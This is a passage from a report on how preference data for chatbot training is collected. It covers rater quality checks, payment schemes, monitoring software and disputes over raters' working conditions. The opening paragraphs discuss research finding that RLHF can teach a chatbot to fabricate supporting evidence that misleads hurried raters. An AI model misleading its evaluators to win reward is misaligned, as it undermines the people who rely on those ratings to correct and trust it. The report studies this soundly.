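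Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the reward model based on general preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 percent to 72 percent and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore made a large difference to accuracy, but the lack of it wasn't the only cause of the original result.

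They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two setups, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is still good evidence that people with three minutes can fall for fabricated support, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF teaches a chatbot to fabricate it.

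The faulty setup may be instructive for someone commissioning ratings. Those reward models had to score arguments without the source, much like a rater who has no time to open it. If a pilot shows that raters can't tell whether an answer is true, the lab shouldn't expect training to produce true answers just because the guidelines require them.

The pilot also has to include answers from later versions of the chatbot. Raters who catch 80 percent of the errors in the original model's answers may catch far fewer after training, because more of the remaining errors are the kind they miss. Wen and colleagues found that, after training, the programs contained fewer of the slips that the students usually looked for first. Repeating the test after each round of training, with researchers or specialists checking the answers without time pressure, would show whether raters are missing a growing share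 of the errors.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have published

None of these studies took place under the conditions in which labs buy most of their data. There appears to be no published experiment in which a commercial vendor randomly varied pay, time limits or the number of people who relay the researchers' instructions, and measured what raters attended to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that there is little direct evidence about strain in preference rating, and that testing their prediction about its effects would require data on individual raters, which companies keep private.

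*HelpSteer3-Preference* hints at what such an experiment might find. Scale AI's raters, who judged the general, science and coding items, mostly said that one response was clearly better. Raters from another vendor, Translated, judged the items in other languages and more often expressed slight preferences. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. Since the two vendors rated different items, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

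A lab placing a large order could settle questions like this with a pilot. It could recruit 240 raters through its vendor and randomly assign them to eight groups of 30, varying the time limit (short or long), the pay (piece rate or hourly wage) and who gives the instructions (a researcher or a team lead). Everyone would judge the same 40 pairs, with planted errors and added length, producing 9,600 ratings. At $10 each, the ratings would cost $96,000, less than a tenth of the $1 million price of 100,000 comparisons.

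Each of the three conditions splits the 240 raters in half, so every comparison has 120 people on each side. Choices by the same person tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information they carry. A standard correction divides the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's choices. If ρ is 0.05, the 4,800 choices on each side are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of around five percentage points.

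The lab would also need to record who quits. If careful raters leave when the time limit is short, those who remain will make worse choices even if the limit hasn't changed how any of them work. The short limit would still have caused the drop in quality, but a lab that looked only at the raters who finished would mistake the drop for a change in their behaviour.

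## Checking the work while it is under way

After the pilot, vendors keep checking raters during production with gold questions, repeated items, reviewers and screen-recording software. None of these checks directly measures careful judgement. Raters can lose pay or work over the results, so they adjust to whatever the checks do measure.

### Gold questions

Suppose each rater gets ten gold questions, hidden among the ordinary pairs, and needs at least eight right to pass. A rater who answers by tossing a coin passes 5.5 percent of the time. One who gets 80 percent of such questions right in the long run fails 32 percent of the time, because ten questions are too few to average out bad luck.

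On a project with 1,000 raters, where 100 guess and 900 are right 80 percent of the time, this test would remove about 95 guessers and 290 of the others. Three quarters of the people removed would have been doing reasonable work.

A longer test would separate guessers from good raters more reliably. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 34, only 0.8 percent of guessers pass, and 1.4 percent of raters who answer correctly 80 percent of the time fail. But at ten minutes a question, the test takes each rater more than eight hours. In one preference dataset collected through Scale, raters judged only about 75 items each.

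Fewer careful raters fail when the questions are easier. If careful raters get 95 percent of the questions right, only about 1 percent of them fail a ten-question test. But someone who reads half the pairs and guesses the rest still passes 45 percent of the time.

Gold questions have to be fairly easy, because the answer must be certain. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the history of the bed and gets two similar accounts. This wouldn't work as a gold question, because a careful rater could pick either. To find clear pairs, they take those for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the recorded choices more than 90 percent of the time.

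This method could cause trouble for a lab that wants to correct an old model's habits. If the reward model favours long answers, it will tend to be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer wins, so raters who always pick the longer one will pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the list. The experts should make sure the shorter answer is right in about half the gold questions and the hedged answer is sometimes wrong.

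The same researchers tested hidden gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting two specific pairs right. Those two pairs looked like the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw a note on each saying that it was an attention check and which response to select. The table shows how often people chose correctly on the remaining seven pairs.

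| Type of check | People who passed it | People who failed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The wider gap supports Liu and colleagues' case for hidden questions, but with 45 people per group and seven questions each, a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

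One of the labelled checks also contradicted the guideline. The user wanted to make an ex feel bad, and the note told raters to select Response 2, which explained how. Raters who followed the guideline and chose the safer answer failed the check. Raters who see a few checks like this may learn to prioritize instructions inside the task over the guideline.

Raters have good reason to try to recognise gold questions, and repetition makes this easier. If 1,000 raters each see ten gold questions from a pool of 100, each gold question appears about 100 times, while an ordinary pair appears perhaps three times. Raters who told each other which questions they had seen would soon identify the repeated ones, a weakness that Checco and colleagues described in 2018. If a lab's researchers rerate some pairs every week, the lab can use the pairs they all agree on as new gold questions.

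### Asking the same question twice

For less obvious pairs, a vendor can have an expert judge a sample of each rater's work and count how often they agree. It can also show raters some pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared these two checks mathematically. (The team overlaps with the one behind the gold-question experiment, and both include a researcher at Meta.)

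In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. When careful, the rater picks answer A with probability p, the share of people in general who would pick it. The expert picks A with probability q. The chance that the two agree is:

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 0.95, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 82.4 percent of the time. On pairs that are harder to judge, with p and q both at 0.7, the rates are 58 and 56.4 percent, so the two raters look almost the same.

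For repeated pairs, let r be the chance that a careful rater makes the same choice twice. A coin-tosser does so half the time, which gives:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(r − 1/2)

The next table applies these formulas to a vendor that wants an 80 percent chance of catching a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, while wrongly accusing at most 5 percent of raters who are always careful.

| Check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, guesses on a fifth | Pairs to check per rater |
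|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (p = q = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 100 |
| Expert, close pairs (p = q = 0.7) | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 5,900 |
| Repeats, r = 0.99 | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 30 |
| Repeats, r = 0.739 | 73.9% | 69.1% | about 540 |

Repeated items work very well as a check if careful raters are nearly always consistent. Liu and colleagues assumed 99 percent consistency in their calculations, while the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences 73.9 percent of the time. Some of the ten were probably careless at times, so careful raters may do better than that, but 99 percent looks optimistic.

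Expert checks are expensive. The researchers estimate that on three of the four real datasets they examined, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater, even with perfect knowledge of how people in general would choose. If each rater judges 1,000 pairs a week and the vendor assesses everyone weekly, the experts would redo roughly a tenth to a half of the work. The researchers point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts as raters.

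Repeats also fail to catch raters who consistently follow a bad rule. A rater who always picks the longer answer will choose the same one each time and get a perfect score, because the model treats careless choices as random. A rater who thinks hard about a close call and changes their mind scores worse. If pay depends on consistency, raters have a reason to adopt simple rules, which are easier to repeat than a judgement. A lab can test for the length rule by lengthening the shorter answer before showing the pair again. Raters who switch more often on these pairs than on unchanged repeats are probably choosing by length.

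### Bonuses that depend on a test

Both papers then examine how well a company can do if pay depends on the results of its checks. They use a principal-agent model, in which the company (the principal) announces a payment rule and the rater (the agent) sees it and decides how careful to be. The company can't observe the rater's care, only the rater's results on n checked items, but it knows enough about the rater's costs and preferences to predict how the rater will respond to each rule.

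Being careful takes effort, and each increase in care takes the rater at least as much effort as the one before. The company gains from better data, but each improvement adds no more value than the last. The rater also dislikes uncertain pay. Liu and colleagues compare what the company achieves with an ideal case in which it can see exactly how careful the rater is and pay accordingly.

They study two payment rules, a fixed bonus for raters who reach a pass mark and pay proportional to the share of checks passed. As the number of checked items, n, grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks like 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and like 1/n with proportional pay. They also prove that no payment rule can shrink it faster than 1/n. If these rates hold at small n, going from 25 to 100 checked items cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about two fifths with a bonus.

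The bonus does worse because raters respond to the pass mark. In an ordinary statistical test, the error rate falls exponentially as the sample grows. But a rater who knows that careful people nearly always pass can be slightly less careful and still expect to pass, so they settle close enough to the pass mark that luck still affects the result. The gold-question paper by Liu and colleagues proves the same rate for a wider class of tests. It also notes that the bonus has an advantage, because the pass mark gives the company a better idea of how careful the rater will be.

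The choice of test affects how much a company has to pay for careful work. Suppose each extra percentage point of care costs a rater $1 worth of effort. On the clear pairs in the table, that extra point raises agreement with the expert by about 0.4 points, so the company has to pay about $2.50 for each point of agreement. On the close pairs, it raises agreement by only 0.08 points, so the company has to pay $12.50.

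At that price, a rater who tossed a coin for every pair would collect $625 for agreeing half the time, and a fully careful rater would collect $725. The company could subtract $625 from everyone's pay, leaving the careful rater with $100. But if it checked only ten pairs, luck would typically raise or lower a rater's pay by nearly $200.

If raters didn't mind that gamble, proportional pay would reach the ideal no matter how few items the company checked. But many of the Outlier workers in the DiPLab study got most of their income from the platform, so they would probably mind it a lot.

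The proofs concern one company and one rater, and a vendor chain breaks several of their assumptions:

- **The buyer of quality pays the rater.** A lab usually pays a vendor, which gains from better data only if the lab can detect the improvement. A quality bonus paid to the vendor may never reach the raters.
- **The rater knows the rule.** Most workers in the Communications Workers of America survey found the standards they had to meet unclear, and they can't aim at a pass mark they don't know.
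- **Care is the same on every pair.** A rater with a three-minute limit may judge the easy pairs carefully and guess on those that need a source check. Easy gold questions would miss this.
- **Only pay is at stake.** A rater who fails may lose all future work, which matters far more than a missed bonus.
- **One account belongs to one rater.** The market in accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated means that several people may produce one score.

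The models still support some practical advice. A lab that wants a quality bonus should write it into the contract as a payment to raters, tell them the rule for earning it, and base it on at least a few dozen items.

### Paying raters to agree with one another

Comparing raters with each other is cheaper than hiring an expert, but it can reward them for predicting other people's choices. For example, three people might judge each pair, with a bonus for everyone in the majority. One rater notices an error in the longer answer but expects 70 percent of raters to pick it anyway. If she picks it too, she misses the bonus only when both of the others choose the shorter answer, so she can expect to get it 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3²), compared with 51 percent (1 − 0.7²) if she picks the correct answer.

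If everyone who notices the error reasons this way, the correct answer's share of choices falls from 30 percent to almost nothing. Agreement between any two raters rises from 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²) to nearly 100 percent, so the vendor can report a large improvement in quality. But the reward model will score the wrong answer above the correct one by much more than the 0.85 points that honest choices would have produced.

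This can happen even if raters never work out these odds. A rater who loses work after making unusual choices will learn which choices are unusual, and may come to think the majority's view is correct.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a payment scheme to discourage raters from agreeing blindly. It pays two raters when they agree on the same item, but deducts the amount of agreement expected between their answers to unrelated items. Two raters who always click the left-hand answer gain nothing, because their answers match just as often on unrelated items.

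Two raters who always pick the longer answer would still be paid very well under this scheme. If the vendor shuffles which answer appears on the left, their clicks match on every shared pair but on only half of the unrelated ones. The scheme pays for any signal that raters share, and they can agree on length more easily than on honesty. A vendor can safely use disagreement to choose which pairs a researcher should review, as long as it doesn't also cut the pay of raters in the minority.

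### Reviewers and spam

Vendors also have reviewers read some of the work. Reviewers can notice a missing reason, an explanation copied from another task or a factual claim that the rater plainly didn't check. But they mostly see the rater's explanation of the choice, so raters learn to write explanations that reviewers accept. A rater who picks the longer answer in five seconds and calls it "more thorough and better organised" will often pass review.

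Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, Scale's programme for Google, that show how much a vendor may have to filter out. According to Futurism, the documents described large amounts of "spam" from contributors, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated with GPT models. Scale replied that it had "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before delivery (quoted in *AI Management*, 2025).

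The documents show that Scale knew about the spam, which gives some support to its reply, but they don't show how much of it reached Google. Reviewers can spot gibberish at a glance, but they need expertise to recognise incorrect information in a specialised field, and a random choice between two answers leaves no trace in the text. Scale's safeguards could therefore have removed nearly all the obvious spam and still let careless ratings through.

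Reviewing can also change which preferences reach the lab. Suppose raters choose the shorter answer in 40 of every 100 pairs, and reviewers who like detail reject a quarter of those choices. The vendor delivers 30 choices for the shorter answer and 60 for the longer one, so the shorter answer's share falls from 40 percent to 33. The lab can't see this unless it also gets the rejected records and the reviewers' reasons. It should ask for them, since the vendor has already paid for them.

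### Raters who use chatbots

A rater who secretly lets a chatbot choose would tend to score well on gold questions, repeated questions and agreement with other raters. In *TaP*, models agreed with each other more often than people did. A good chatbot would also get most clear gold questions right and usually make the same choice when a question was repeated. The lab's quality figures would therefore improve even though it was paying human prices for a chatbot's preferences.

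In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a chatbot. They based the estimate on keystroke records and software that classifies text as human or synthetic, but had only a few dozen summaries. A chatbot also saves more time on summarising than on rating that only requires a click, although many projects require raters to write a reason as well.

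By September 2026, vendors were removing people from OpenAI projects for using AI. Two of the three contractors Cox spoke to said people had lost work for this reason. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that many in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using it and showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

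Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

An internal document that Cox obtained bans reviewers from using detection tools such as GPTZero because "They are not reliable." Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. They have to judge the overall pattern of a person's work, looking for repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast completion. Mercor's investment in detection tools doesn't necessarily conflict with the ban on GPTZero and similar tools, since software can record when a rater pastes in text without having to analyse the text's style.

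Banning unreliable detectors is sensible, but nobody has published figures on how reliable the reviewers are. One contractor said of Slack channels where people post examples and ask whether they are AI, "Usually the answer is yes". The people answering presumably cannot confirm it.

The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because raters who know the signs can hide them. That makes cheating harder, but it also leaves honest raters whose writing is formulaic with no way to respond. Some signs are easy to guess anyway. Raters can delete the dashes, and they can make the time logs useless by waiting a few minutes before submitting. A short call in which the rater explains two recent choices would be fairer, and a rater who had never read the answers would find it harder to pass.

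Gold questions can help distinguish deliberate sabotage from random guessing. The contractor who admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose told Cox that they doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. A rater who always picked the worst answer would get almost none of ten clear gold questions right, while someone choosing at random would get zero or one right only about 1 percent of the time. The lab could even recover the information by reversing the saboteur's choices. But the same rater would look perfectly consistent on repeated pairs, and one who recognised the gold questions could answer those correctly and sabotage the rest.

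### What tracking software records

Vendors also monitor raters' computers. On Outlier, a tool called Hubstaff takes screenshots of workers' browsers to check which pages they visit, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian investigation. Terms Outlier published in August 2026 provide for about one screenshot a minute on some projects, and sometimes for video, Centrum.cz reports. Outlier warns that these recordings can include private messages and information about other people.

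The terms limit this monitoring to working sessions in which the worker has allowed screen sharing. A Scale spokesperson told Reuters that contributors opt in and switch the tool on themselves. Workers who refuse presumably can't work on projects that require it.

The privacy group noyb has filed complaints against Scale about other software on Outlier. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The Straits Times reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be rebuilt into a video of the whole session. According to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, noyb also alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook get access to workers' IP addresses and contact details. In the complaints, noyb says that four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December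 2025 and May 2026, but none received an answer.

noyb filed two of the complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It argues that Scale has no sufficient legal basis for some of the tracking and collects more than it needs. It wants regulators to fine the company and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. The regulators still have to decide whether Scale broke the law.

Scale rejects the complaints and says it disclosed its practices to workers and doesn't sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models. In the statement Reuters quotes, Scale doesn't specify which claims it considers inaccurate. Workers had some notice of the identity checks, at least, because Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for one of its platforms provides for face and document checks "at regular intervals".

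Workplace-monitoring platforms appear to share workers' data with third parties often. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine platforms and found that all of them sent workers' names, email addresses or other identifying details to third parties, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. However, data leaving a worker's browser doesn't prove that anyone used it for advertising.

Screenshots of a rating task can also show a lab's prompts and an unreleased model's answers. noyb doesn't allege that any of this material leaked, but a lab that makes raters use a code name should also find out who stores the recordings of their screens.

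### Can keystrokes show attention?

Keystroke logs are most useful when the rater has to write. A 40-word explanation pasted in all at once probably came from somewhere else, perhaps a chatbot or the rater's own notes. If a rater retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone, the log will look like ordinary writing but with fewer corrections.

A comparison may take only one click, so a rater who spends eight minutes reading and thinking about two answers produces almost as little input as one who has left the desk. If the software marks both as idle and the vendor stops paying, raters learn to keep the mouse moving. The recording then shows more activity, but raters who would otherwise read without touching anything have to interrupt their reading.

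Screenshots can also miss short actions. Screenshots taken once a minute catch a 20-second visit to a source only a third of the time. If the source appears in the screenshots for 20 percent of tasks, raters may have opened it in 60 percent. A vendor that removed raters because the screenshots didn't show them checking sources would remove many who had checked.

Logs are better evidence that a rater didn't read something than that they did, because a rater can scroll to the bottom without taking anything in. If the second half of an answer never appeared on the rater's screen, the rater can't have judged that half there. If no raters opened the source, their choices can't show whether the answer matched it, unless they already knew the subject.

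For research on honesty, a lab could therefore collect much less than the complaints against Scale describe. It could record how long each pair was open, whether both answers were fully displayed and whether the rater opened the source. It could also tell raters that it records this. If pay depended on opening the source, raters would open it and close it without reading it. If pay didn't depend on it, the lab could compare how often raters missed planted errors when they opened the source and when they didn't. If they missed them just as often either way, they were probably not reading the source, or it was too hard to use in the time they had.

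## Pausing, moving and ending a project

A lab that wants 100,000 comparisons can order 20,000 first, train on them and check the result before paying for more. If each comparison costs $10, a mistake in the instructions then wastes at most $200,000 instead of $1 million. But raters usually aren't paid while they wait for the lab to test its model, and different people may be doing the work when it resumes.

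### How an order proceeds

People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza for his 2026 article. A lab discovers that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists work until they have produced a batch of data, and the vendor pauses the job while the lab sees how the batch affects the model. The lab may then ask for slightly different data, or for only organic chemists, and the other chemists leave the project. It may also move to another vendor, switch to biology or decide that it has enough data.

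A project can also end because the model has improved. One linguist wrote rubrics for requests that a model couldn't handle, and used to submit three or four a week. By late 2025 he struggled to submit even one, because the model found the right papers even for obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. If the lab was paying for their time, each rubric now cost three or four times as much.

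Vendors often get little warning. The senior employee who told Dzieza that labs keep vendors in the dark said that when a purchase falls through, the vendor has already trained a thousand people, who all want to know why there isn't any work. The lab may only have been comparing offers. Vendors therefore keep many people available and, in the employee's words, "don't really make promises to people."

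Raters may not know when a project will start or how long it will last, sometimes because their team leads don't know either. bianet reports that the team leads on the project that Victoria, the communications expert, worked on seemed not to know from one day to the next whether it would continue. A screenwriter at Mercor heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. At Mindrift, people had to post elephant emojis to show interest in a project called Elephant, and a South African worker quoted by the Pulitzer Center said that anyone who wasn't fast enough missed out. When tasks finally appeared on one Mercor project, a worker asked on Slack how long they would last, and another asked whether it was safe to go to sleep.

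### Why waiting costs the vendor so little

If 1,000 raters normally work 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, paying them through a three-week pause would cost $1.8 million. If they are independent contractors, the vendor doesn't have to pay them for the pause. American contractors also get no paid leave, overtime pay or unemployment benefits from this work. Cook reports that Outlier's terms allow it to deactivate an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason".

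When raters are not paid for waiting, a vendor can recruit more people than it needs and finish each batch sooner, but each rater gets less work. An order of 60,000 ten-minute comparisons takes 10,000 hours, which is ten hours each for 1,000 raters or three hours and 20 minutes each for 3,000. A rater who waits two unpaid hours for each paid hour at $30 earns an average of $10 an hour.

Overhiring also makes the raters harder to train and test. In the example, each rater makes 60 comparisons in the smaller group but only 20 in the larger one, so raters in the larger group get a third of the practice. The vendor also can't give them a 50-question gold test, because it would be longer than the 20 comparisons they were hired to make.

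### Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

In March 2024 Scale's platform Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Many found out when they tried to log in, Gold writes in a summary of Rest of World's reporting. Remotasks also stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including India, Vietnam, Thailand and Poland.

Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice. According to Infobae, it later admitted that workers in Kenya had never received the notices and blamed operational errors. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) quotes an email that some Kenyans did get. The email gave 8 March as the closing date and said Remotasks had already removed them from their projects.

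Scale has also given different reasons for leaving Kenya. It cited "enhanced security protocols" to Rest of World. More than a year later, it said it had closed Kenyan labellers' accounts because they had broken its internal rules, Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP investigation. Both reasons could be true if Scale had found many traded accounts. But rule-breaking by some raters doesn't explain why it closed the platform to everyone in Kenya.

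Scale told AFP that it had paid for all completed tasks. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, gives a different account, based on interviews with former colleagues. The payment service AirTM began investigating money from Remotasks in December 2023. It then froze workers' accounts and returned the money to Remotasks, saying the workers had obtained it improperly. Scale may be counting payments that workers received but could never withdraw. Okinyi now runs an advocacy group for data workers and isn't neutral, but Scale and AirTM could document the disputed transfers.

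### Four other ways to lose a pool of raters

On Surge's platform DataAnnotation.tech, being removed can look the same as a shortage of work. Workers who log in and find no tasks call it "the dash of death". A Texan who was teaching voice models to answer with appropriate feeling found his dashboard empty one morning in 2025. He realised Surge had dropped him when the support button didn't work. He never learned whether his ratings had been poor, and without the button he couldn't tell anyone which instructions had confused him.

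More than 200 contractors who rated Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to WIRED reporting summarised by Goreja (2025). More of them worked through GlobalLogic than through any other vendor. Rojas reports that GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people in September, after several had complained about pay gaps and called for better conditions. The two counts may overlap. Many of the workers think GlobalLogic was retaliating. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google again said its supplier was responsible, though it said it audits suppliers and expects them to treat workers fairly.

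Musen, Mercor's Instagram project for Meta, ended on 11 November 2025 because of "project scope changes", according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Contractors told Forbes that in the project's last weeks Mercor had at times paused the work and cut the hours it had promised. Managers had nevertheless kept telling people how happy the client was, said a contractor quoted in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* (Wilkins).

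Mercor then offered the same people a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21, citing steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours in its email. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need to work just over 26 on Nova to earn the same. One person who accepted said the work was functionally the same. It isn't clear from the reporting whether Meta had cut what it paid or Mercor kept the difference.

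Sama's workers in Nairobi were employees, but on 16 April 2026 the company announced that it was making more than 1,000 of them redundant because Meta had ended its contract. A worker whom Arends calls Grace said that this followed a Swedish newspaper's investigation into the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses record. She said Meta emptied all the task queues around midnight on the day the story came out in February. Grace had been with Sama for more than a decade and earned about $230 a month. Employment gave her a formal redundancy process, which Remotasks workers didn't have, but it couldn't stop Meta from withdrawing the work overnight.

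### What interruptions may do to the data

Nobody seems to have published ratings from before and after any of these events, so the effects on preference data have to be inferred from reporting on what happened to raters. Musen and much of the work on Remotasks also involved labelling images or videos, not choosing between chatbot answers.

Projects lose experienced people. A consultant for the Russian search company Yandex told bianet that his team of 30 had worked together for two years when they learned by email that the project was over. It is reasonable to infer that replacements would judge differently, since raters learn things in practice that the guidelines leave out, as they did in the OpenAI summary project.

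A change in the mix of raters can change the data even if each rater judges as before. Suppose experienced raters choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one 80 percent of the time, and newcomers do so 60 percent of the time. If experienced raters make 60 percent of the choices before a pause, raters choose the correct answer 72 percent of the time overall. If experienced raters make only 25 percent of the choices afterwards, that figure falls to 65 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer's lead in score shrinks from 0.94 points to 0.62.

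A lab may pause a project to find out whether its data has improved the model. If the raters change during the pause, and the lab then asks them to compare the old and new chatbots, a fall in the new chatbot's win rate could come from the new model or the different raters.

Pay cuts can also change who does the work. The content marketer Katya turned down Nova because of the rate, while others told reporters that they couldn't afford to refuse. A Mercor supervisor wrote on Slack that the company wouldn't actively recruit in states where the minimum wage was above $16, such as California, although people already on the project could stay. Where recruits live hardly matters for tagging shoes in a video, but it might matter for judging which health advice sounds trustworthy.

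The mix of raters changes more abruptly when a vendor leaves a country. Remotasks' departure from Nigeria in March 2024 could have provided a test of the theory that raters there taught chatbots to use "delve". A lab that kept records of raters' choices could compare those from before and after the departure, provided that Nigerians had rated chatbot answers for it and the guidelines had stayed the same.

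Workers hurry when tasks are scarce. On Katya's second Mercor project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead. Everyone then dropped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could while a progress bar showed how many tasks were left. She and others saw the rush firsthand, but nobody measured whether it made their judgements worse.

A shared queue can damage the data even if nobody hurries more than usual, because fast raters take most of the tasks. Suppose 50 raters need three minutes per comparison and another 50 need ten. In an hour the fast group finishes 1,000 comparisons and the slow group 300. If the fast raters choose a persuasive wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the slow raters 20 percent, the wrong answer gets 660 of the 1,300 choices, or 51 percent, and the reward model scores it higher than the right one. If every rater had received 13 comparisons, the wrong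 answer would have got 40 percent and scored lower.

A lab can prevent this by having the vendor reserve an equal number of tasks for each rater. The slow group would need two hours and ten minutes to finish its share, so the batch would arrive about 70 minutes later. Raters could also stop watching Slack, since nobody else could take their tasks.

The evidence that raters keep quiet for fear of removal is more mixed. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 Levario, a task lead on a team of Google raters, said GlobalLogic had deleted posts about working conditions and held a meeting to discourage more. GlobalLogic also introduced a new policy for its internal social channels after Levario circulated a union survey. People who have seen this may hesitate to report a bad guideline, but the deleted posts were about working conditions, not how to rate. Raters on Victoria's project asked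 questions but rarely got answers. A lab that hears no questions therefore can't assume that its instructions are clear. Raters may be afraid to ask, or a team lead may be ignoring their questions, and the lab can't tell which.

### Are the raters really contractors?

The low cost of keeping raters waiting depends on their legal status, which American workers have challenged in court. Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, he alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice.

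California presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that disagrees has to prove three things:

- The worker is free from its control.
- The work lies outside its usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is hard for Scale to meet, because rating and labelling data is its business.

Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle but deny that they broke the law. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale or its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Infobae reports that lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million. That would leave about $8.3 million before other costs, or $830 each if there were 10,000 claimants.

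The court gave the settlement preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge hadn't ruled by 17 November. Approval wouldn't decide whether raters are employees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, argues that Scale was willing to pay because the test is hard to meet. That is plausible, though companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

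Other cases are at earlier stages. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the firm's May 2025 suit against Surge for unpaid wages and overtime. In Texas, the plaintiffs in White v. Mercor argue that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers, since it sets their rates, controls their hours and watches their screens. Mercor wants each worker to arbitrate individually, in private hearings that would probably reveal less about how it manages raters. On 12 November 2026, the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, but the text of its decision wasn't public four days later.

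Since at least August 2024, the US Labor Department had been investigating whether Scale, HireArt and Upwork complied with federal wage law. It dropped the inquiry on 9 May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*. Gazetteer SF links the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work, so the decision doesn't show that investigators had cleared the companies. Scale said feedback from contributors was overwhelmingly positive and that it works hard to pay them fairly.

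Training raters closely, correcting them and setting their hours are all signs of control, so a vendor that wants to keep calling them contractors has a reason to do less of all three. In California, doing less may not help much, because a vendor that can't meet the second condition of the state's contractor test loses anyway. A lab that wants to work closely with raters can avoid this conflict by paying for a vendor that employs them.

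### The EU's platform work directive

Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament who helped get the EU's platform work directive passed in 2024, told AFP that the directive doesn't mention click workers. But its general definition appears to cover many of them. It applies to platforms that organise paid work by individuals and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. The work can be online and the platform can be headquartered outside the EU, but the worker has to do the work inside it. Outlier's European raters seem to fit that description, while its raters in Kenya don't because they work outside the EU.

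The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also have a human decide whether to close an account, and give written reasons when an automated system supported the decision. Leaving a worker with an empty dashboard and no explanation would be hard to reconcile with those rules. But a lab could still end a project without closing anyone's account, so the directive doesn't prevent sudden pauses.

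Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Raters' actual rights will depend on those laws and on how courts apply them to companies that prefer to describe their business as selling data, not organising work.

### Closing or pausing with less loss

Labs already impose some conditions on their vendors. Anthropic, for example, told AFP that it requires vendors to pay raters at least $16 an hour. A lab could also require an orderly pause. The following steps assume a project with 400 raters who earn $30 an hour and a vendor that charges the lab twice that rate.

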